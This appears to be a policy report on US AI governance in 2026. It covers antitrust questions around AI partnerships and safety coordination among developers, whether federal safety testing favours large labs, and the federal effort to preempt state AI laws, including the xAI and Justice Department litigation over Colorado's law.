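The president has less power to make the FTC win. The commission can enforce only the statutes it has, and in a contested case it must eventually persuade judges who do not work for him. A company can also argue that an investigation is unlawful retaliation for its speech, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore makes it easier for a president to protect a favoured company than to break up one he dislikes, though a long investigation is expensive for the company.

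The Court's majority saw direct presidential control as a source of accountability, because voters can hold a president responsible for what the FTC does. In AI, that control also creates a conflict of interest, because several companies the antitrust agencies watch, including Nvidia and Google, signed the president's safety accord. Even if a decision not to sue one of them were sound, outsiders would still wonder whether the conflict had influenced it.

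### Does concentration keep new companies out?

The argument that control of these inputs limits competition rests on how scarce they can be. In late 2023 one developer told reporters that it was "literally not possible to get access" to AI servers without an existing contract with a big cloud company or payment in advance. A start-up without either must find an investor with chips, and the investors with the most chips also make models. If the start-up does well, a larger company can hire its founders before it becomes a serious threat. The senators who wrote to the agencies in February 2026 regard these deals as effectively mergers.

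There is also a case that the partnerships help competition, because developing AI models is so expensive. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few investors other than the cloud companies could supply both that much money and the computing. Without Microsoft, Amazon and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have become strong enough to compete with Google's own models. The partnerships also put some pressure on Nvidia. Anthropic is a large customer for Amazon's and Google's alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and it helps Amazon improve its Trainium chips.

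The history since 2023 supports this second case for the two developers that found a partner early. Both have gained more suppliers through bargaining rather than government action. This history is weaker evidence about other companies, because those that never got enough computing power left few traces and the FTC did not question them. The FTC should repeat the study and require start-ups and smaller cloud companies to answer, because they would know whether a big supplier had turned them away for a bad reason.

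The FTC or the Justice Department could challenge a partnership's exclusive terms and access to a partner's customer figures, or negotiate their removal in a settlement, and leave the investment alone. Those terms create most of the risk and do much less to help a developer compete than the money and discounted computing do. OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their exclusive terms in 2025 and kept doing business together, which suggests that such a partnership can survive without exclusivity.

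## Do the safety instruments favour the largest companies?

Safety rules can also keep new AI developers out of the market, if only large companies can afford to comply or if officials consult only large companies. The federal instruments have probably done little to keep new developers out so far, because most are voluntary or apply only to the most capable models. The unpublished testing framework is the most likely exception. Large developers complain that antitrust law discourages them from agreeing with each other on safety.

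### How a safety rule can protect incumbents

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose secure storage, lawyers and staff to help the testers cost a developer $5 million per model. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and 25% to the cost of one that took $20 million. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's safety proposals to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs could never afford.

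Under the testing framework, the large developers that officials briefed in August can plan a launch around the review, while everyone else has to guess. A developer could also reward good customers through its say over who becomes a trusted partner.

Open-weight developers are in an unusual position because they could let officials try a model before publishing its weights, but could not withdraw it afterwards if someone found a problem. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials left out open models and defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that this could help open-weight companies because they face fewer obstacles, or hurt them if customers move to closed models that look "government-approved".

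### The coalition's request

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the letter. The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wrote that confidentiality "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs", and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations.

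In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), some senators gave the administration 30 days to explain the public process and standards by which it limits access to advanced models.

The coalition did not name any developer that had lost business because of the framework. Its argument is therefore a prediction, but it still adds to the case for publishing the procedure.

### What the other side replies

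Amodei answered the charge of self-interest in a post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading developers and help their smaller competitors, and that California's frontier AI law completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish some information about it and report serious incidents. But few small companies train models that large.

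A high threshold keeps costs down. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting proposal would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, which would have cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. That is less than 0.1% of what Amodei said it cost to train a single leading model that year. No comparable estimate for the 2026 framework appears to be public.

Under the framework, the review period may be a bigger burden than the paperwork. Axios reported that a model under review would be held in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes these limits to cover the developer's own staff. A company with several strong models could carry on with the others, while a start-up with only one would have to wait.

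Early access for banks and power companies has a clear security purpose, but choosing them by published criteria would serve that purpose just as well. The Federation of American Scientists article proposed basing these criteria on a partner's function, which would leave less room for favouritism.

The government has also been hardest on a leading company. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks in June, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for about as long. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, called the administration's responses to the two companies' models "haphazard". This treatment is strong evidence that officials were not trying to protect Anthropic. But a similar shutdown could be harder on a small developer, because Anthropic could spare engineers to build a new classifier with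 government testers and had other models to sell in the meantime.

Some opponents of regulation object to testing because of the delays it could cause. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, argued that an agency for AI testing would "create long queues" and put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, Fortune (2026) reported. This objection has little to do with company size, but queues would hurt start-ups most, because they have less money to cover their expenses while they wait.

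### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Some of the best evidence on how regulation affects new companies comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It found that the law drove out about a third of existing apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

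That result is a poor guide to the effects of federal AI instruments. The GDPR covers almost any app that handles Europeans' personal data, however small its maker, and no federal AI instrument covers companies nearly that small.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found an effect that might carry over better. Just after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

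Cautious AI buyers could behave the same way if they came to treat a federal review as an endorsement, even though no official had told them to. There is no public evidence yet that they do.

### Which agreements are risky?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. A company that loses a private suit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

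*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reviews the ways AI developers might cooperate. The risk depends mostly on whether they agree to compete less.

| What rivals agree to do | Usual risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and newly found flaws | Low | It improves everyone's product and limits nobody's output |
| Write a common technical standard | Low, if the process is open | Each company still decides what to build and when to sell it |
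| Share computing power for safety research | Moderate | They may learn about each other's plans |
| Tell each other future prices or release dates | High | They can use the information to avoid competing |
| Fix prices, limit training or delay releases | Very high | A court may refuse to consider their reasons |

Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than a non-lawyer might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition is too dangerous for their industry.

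### A shared test

Several developers could adopt the same test of whether a model can break into a network, with each deciding for itself how to act on the result. If this agreement faced an antitrust challenge, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the developers would probably win. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further.

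Companies can face antitrust liability if they use a shared test to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a standards body with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect the steel companies from antitrust liability. Closed-model developers would run a similar risk if they wrote a test that no open-weight model could pass and persuaded customers to require it.

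### A shared delay

Developers could agree that when one model fails the test, all of them will stop work on similar models until someone finds a fix. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed several versions of this scheme in 2023. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) compares the legal risks of those versions.

If each developer decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk, but any of them can carry on developing. If they sign a contract with each other, a court might find it illegal per se as a limit on output. If each signs separately with an independent auditor who orders the pauses, they have a better defence, although one company's failure still holds back another's product. A pause works only if the companies commit to it, check on each other and punish cheating, and all of those are evidence of an illegal agreement.

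A government request gives companies limited protection from antitrust law. OpenAI could safely delay GPT-5.6 at the White House's request because it had made no deal with a rival. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had quietly approved of it.

The issue is already in court. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate, and Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business).

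*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. Amodei said some conversations would need a waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

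That inference is weak, because a careful company may ask for legal protection even when it thinks its conduct is lawful. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but they will still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, rather than just talked about safety, and that customers were harmed as a result. No ruling on these questions appears to have become public by early December.

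### Meetings under the accord

All four defendants belong to companies that signed the White House accord 11 days later and promised to meet regularly on standards. The promise itself is probably lawful, as are meetings about how to monitor a model or report an incident.

Safety talks between AI companies would create an antitrust risk if one company said its model was due in March and a competitor offered to wait until April. Companies in other industries reduce this risk with a written agenda, a lawyer in the room and minutes. The AI companies could also send safety engineers instead of the executives who set prices and launch dates. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) regard the industry's request for an exemption as a ruse, but even they offer a way to structure safety talks.

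### Ways to settle the doubts

A company can ask the Justice Department's antitrust division for a business review letter, in which the division says whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan. The division issued more than 150 such letters between 1991 and 2021 and then stopped. It restarted the programme on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Answers used to take three to six months and could take longer now because the division is short of staff. AI developers may release several models in that time.

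The company must hand over all relevant data. The letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so a favourable one would not have prevented the *Buist* suit. A letter would work best for a lasting arrangement, such as a shared test. No letter on AI safety appears to have become public.

New agency guidance would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC invited comments on it in February. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning conditions under which the agencies would not sue. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes a safe harbour for research partners with a combined market share of up to 25%. That would suit small developers but probably would not cover an agreement among the leading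 ones, whose combined share is far larger. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines yet.

Congress could go further and create an antitrust exemption. It did so for sharing information about cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that law is temporary and lapsed for six weeks in late 2025, so companies have to check that it is still in force. Another statute limits damages for registered research ventures but does not cover agreements to restrict output. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but no such exemption appears to have become law.

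The administration is hostile to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration complained that the companies want to protect themselves from competition (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

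The "moat-digging" complaint would be fair if the leading companies got the government to slow everyone, because they would keep their lead. It fits less well if they slowed down alone, because their challengers could catch up, and Amodei says he would leave those challengers unconstrained. Customers would still wait longer for better models.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or review letters. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber chose the experts and published no count of their answers, so the survey is better evidence of what experts argue than of how many agree. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law leaves more room for safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination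 Amid Antitrust Debate*).

The president already has one way to protect an agreement among companies from antitrust claims without a new law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire with the rest of the act, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the companies involved a defence against such claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Federal officials used the section to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but they do not appear to have used it for AI. The section would be much harder to apply to a shared delay than to an exchange of threat information.

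Felstead prefers a statute that tells developers when to stop, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Such a statute would also spare small developers if its threshold were high enough. He considers legislation the least likely option in the near term.

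## Can an executive order override state AI laws?

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or treaty, or a valid agency rule made under a statute can do that. Several states have passed AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to limit these laws. It directs federal agencies to sue states, list burdensome laws, withhold money and look for federal rules that might displace state ones. The clearest result so far is in Colorado, which rewrote its law after xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court.

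### What displaces a state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute. It can also preempt state law implicitly, by regulating a subject so fully that it leaves the states no room or by passing a statute that conflicts with state law. A conflict exists if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

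President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with the state because no treaty or statute gave Bush the power to override its procedures. A president can displace state law by order if Congress has given him authority over the subject, as it has for labour relations inside federal agencies. Congress has given him no general authority over how private companies develop AI.

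### The laws at issue

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), singles out one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024, which covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. According to Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, the law gave companies two main duties. They had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of, or unequal results for, groups such as races or sexes. They also had to tell consumers about matters such as training data and foreseeable risks.

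California's frontier AI law of September 2025 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act deal with catastrophic risks instead. Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, a large developer must publish its plan for managing severe risks and follow it. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states can fine developers that don't comply.

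No federal instrument requires any of this. The testing framework and the September accord are both voluntary.

### What the order set in motion

Most of the order's deadlines fell on 11 March 2026, and agencies missed nearly all of them. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reviewed the agencies' progress for the Washington Legal Foundation on 22 June (WLF, 2026).

| Instrument | Due | Latest known standing |
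|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 22 June |
| Commerce notice on broadband grants | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 22 June |
| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on 22 June |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; no final version appears to have followed |
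| Proposal for a federal statute | No deadline | White House framework published on 20 March |

### Grounds for suing a state

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. But a court cannot strike down a state law for conflicting with a president's policy, so the task force needs another legal ground. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the task force may also use any other legal theory the department identifies.

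The commerce argument starts from Congress's power over trade between states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. The argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. California's AI law would be especially hard to attack as protectionist, because most of the developers it regulates are Californian.

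The argument from existing regulations has a simpler problem. There are hardly any for a state safety law to conflict with.

A First Amendment challenge might be more likely to succeed against the safety laws. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. A state could respond that safety incident reports contain plain facts about a product, and courts give states much more room to require factual disclosures.

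### A list, and money that depends on it

The Commerce list would have no legal force, and a listed state could keep enforcing its law. But much of the rest of the order depends on the list, which identifies targets for the task force, determines which states lose broadband money and triggers the FCC's deadline to act. In February, two House Republicans urged Commerce to include Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

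The money comes from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for "non-deployment funds", meaning BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with such a law could keep it and still get a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.

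The government argues that Congress lets Commerce decide how states may use the money. The weak point is that the 2021 statute does not mention AI. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court requires them to be clear to the states in advance and related to the purpose of the programme. Trump's lawyers evidently saw the problem with the second requirement, because the order directs Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband. That link will be hard to show, since a state's rules on hiring software, for example, do not affect how well a fibre cable works.

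The delay has left companies unsure which laws will last, but it may suit the administration. The fear of losing money may make a state hesitate to pass a new law, but it is a weaker basis for a lawsuit than an actual loss. A state that had lost money could sue and would have a good chance of winning.

### The FCC and the limits of its statute

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. The order directs its chairman to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid FCC rule could preempt such laws, and it would seriously threaten the California and New York laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure requirements.

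It is unclear whether the FCC has any authority over AI models. Its statute covers communication by wire and radio, and a model is neither a phone line nor a broadcaster, even if people reach it over the internet. The commission lost a similar case in 2019. It had given up its power to impose net neutrality rules on internet providers, then tried to forbid states from imposing their own. A federal appeals court held that the FCC could not preempt state rules in an area where it had no authority.

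### The FTC's theory of accuracy

The FTC has made more progress. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and Trump told the commission to explain when that ban preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement, which names Colorado's law as an example.

Suppose a developer sells a model that ranks job applicants and recommends 40% of the men but only 25% of the women. The developer adjusts the model to bring the two rates closer and reduce its liability in Colorado. On the FTC's theory, employers expect a ranking designed only to find the best applicants, so a developer that doesn't disclose the adjustment deceives them. If Colorado's law required that deception, nobody could obey both it and the federal ban on deception, and the state law would have to yield.

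But the developer could tell employers about the adjustment, which would probably satisfy both. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC accepts truthful disclosure as a defence, though the disclosure would have to be prominent, and a line "buried in terms of service" might not be enough. The law firm thinks the FTC could instead argue that state laws obstruct the aim of Section 5 by pressing developers into changes they cannot easily explain. The theory also assumes that the unadjusted ranking was the accurate one. If the model had learned from managers who underrated women, the adjusted ranking could be closer to the truth.

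A policy statement is also a weak way to preempt state laws, since it only announces how the FTC reads its statute, and courts decide for themselves whether that reading is right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argued that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has left in place, and that having the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate violates the First Amendment.

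### xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. It argued that the law violated free speech by making developers choose training data and shape models' answers to produce the results Colorado preferred. xAI (2026) also quoted Weiser's own statement from August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and had to be fixed.

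On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department relied only on equal protection, and *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) separates its claim into two parts.

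The first part of the argument is that Colorado forces developers to discriminate, because a company that must prevent unequal results between races, even unintended ones, has to pay attention to race when it designs the model. Federal employment law has held employers liable for some unintended unequal results since 1971, so a court that accepted this reasoning in full would put that law in doubt too.

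The second part concerns an exemption in Colorado's law for discrimination meant to increase diversity. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions helps the government here. Colorado could reply that the Constitution restrains what states do, and that a state does not itself discriminate by exempting some private conduct from a law.

No judge has ruled on either part. Three days after the department stepped in, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause in enforcement that the parties had jointly requested, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). Jung counts this as the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement", but that overstates what happened because Weiser had agreed to the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*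 (2026) reports that Colorado will not penalise or investigate anything a company does until 14 days after the court rules on an injunction. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI's deadline to request one was 28 days after Colorado adopted either implementing rules or a new law.

On 14 May, Colorado repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with a narrower statute, SB 26-189, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, says the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of the claims moot.

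The lawsuit probably sped up a change that Colorado's leaders already wanted. Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the law in 2024, and a special session in August 2025 only delayed it. When xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill that year to amend the law. The replacement became law five weeks later, although legislators were also under pressure from the end of the legislative session and the old law's start date of 30 June.

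The rewrite has not ended the dispute. The FTC complained in its July proposal that a developer might still be liable in Colorado for discrimination caused by its customers. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing, enforcement remained suspended, and Weiser had scheduled a 26 October hearing on detailed rules.

### A state wins in Minnesota

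xAI did worse in a second case, which it brought without the Justice Department. Minnesota had banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic images of people's intimate parts from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it restricted speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an emergency order on 31 July and an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

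The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Because the ruling rested on delay, it offers little guidance on whether states may regulate AI in general, though it suggests that companies will have trouble blocking laws against widely recognised harms.

### Did the other states back down?

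In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws, down from 39 in the same period of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), which suggests that federal pressure may have contributed. Part of the drop is due to legislative calendars, because four legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

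The content of the laws has changed more clearly. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that legislators were moving from broad bills on bias, some of which their governors had vetoed, to narrower ones on subjects such as children's use of chatbots. In Connecticut, for example, employers giving notice of mass layoffs have since October had to disclose whether AI was involved. The governors' objections began before Trump's order, so the order can explain only some of this shift. On 1 December, a technology industry association was still reporting growth in state regulation (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

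### The White House turns to Congress

Congress could override state AI laws directly, which the order attempts to do indirectly, but it has refused several times. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general opposed the idea, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. Trump signed his order three weeks later.

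The order directed the president's advisers to propose a federal statute, and the White House published the proposal in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and also supports protections for children and limits on how much data centres raise electricity prices. Under the order, the proposal could not call for preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

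Members of Congress have offered three main versions:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state laws that conflict with its own provisions.
- The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have CAISI help agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state laws by implication, which seems doubtful, because courts rarely treat voluntary advice as a reason to displace a state law.
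- The Great American AI Act, the House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt state rules aimed specifically at developing AI models, but only for three years. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

The House draft would probably displace much of the California and New York safety laws, which concern how developers build models and manage their risks. Colorado's law would have a better chance of surviving because it concerns decisions made with AI, even though it is the one state law that Trump's order singles out.

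In return, the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three bills had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

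### One rule or fifty?

The administration's best argument is that developers sell the same model everywhere, and keeping track of 50 sets of rules is costly, especially for start-ups. Large states can also end up setting the rules for the rest. If California's rules lead a company to change a model, users in Ohio, who had no vote in California, get the changed model too.

The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws contradict each other. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's, and the three frontier laws are very similar. They also exempt most start-ups from their main duties. The cost argument is stronger for rules on hiring tools and chatbots, which apply to many more companies and vary more from state to state.

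Supporters of state law reply that if Congress preempted the safety laws without replacing them, developers would lose their only general legal duty to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. They also argue that mistakes in state laws do less harm. Colorado passed a law its governor doubted, argued about it for two years and replaced it before it took effect. A national law with the same faults would have covered the whole country and been harder to repeal. State legislators, unlike a federal task force, also have to answer to the people who live under their laws.

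The companies disagree. xAI has gone to court, but Musk supported a stricter California safety bill in 2024. He seems to object more to state laws on bias and content than to state safety rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies that cooperate with the federal government from state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigns for a single national standard. Anthropic, which supported California's law, wants courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts "in favor of preserving state authority", as Jung quotes it.

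A federal law that imposed real duties on AI developers would make preemption easier to defend, because developers would have one set of obligations instead of several. The House draft at least attempts this. Trump has asked for preemption while opposing new federal legislation on AI safety, so states have little reason to accept it.
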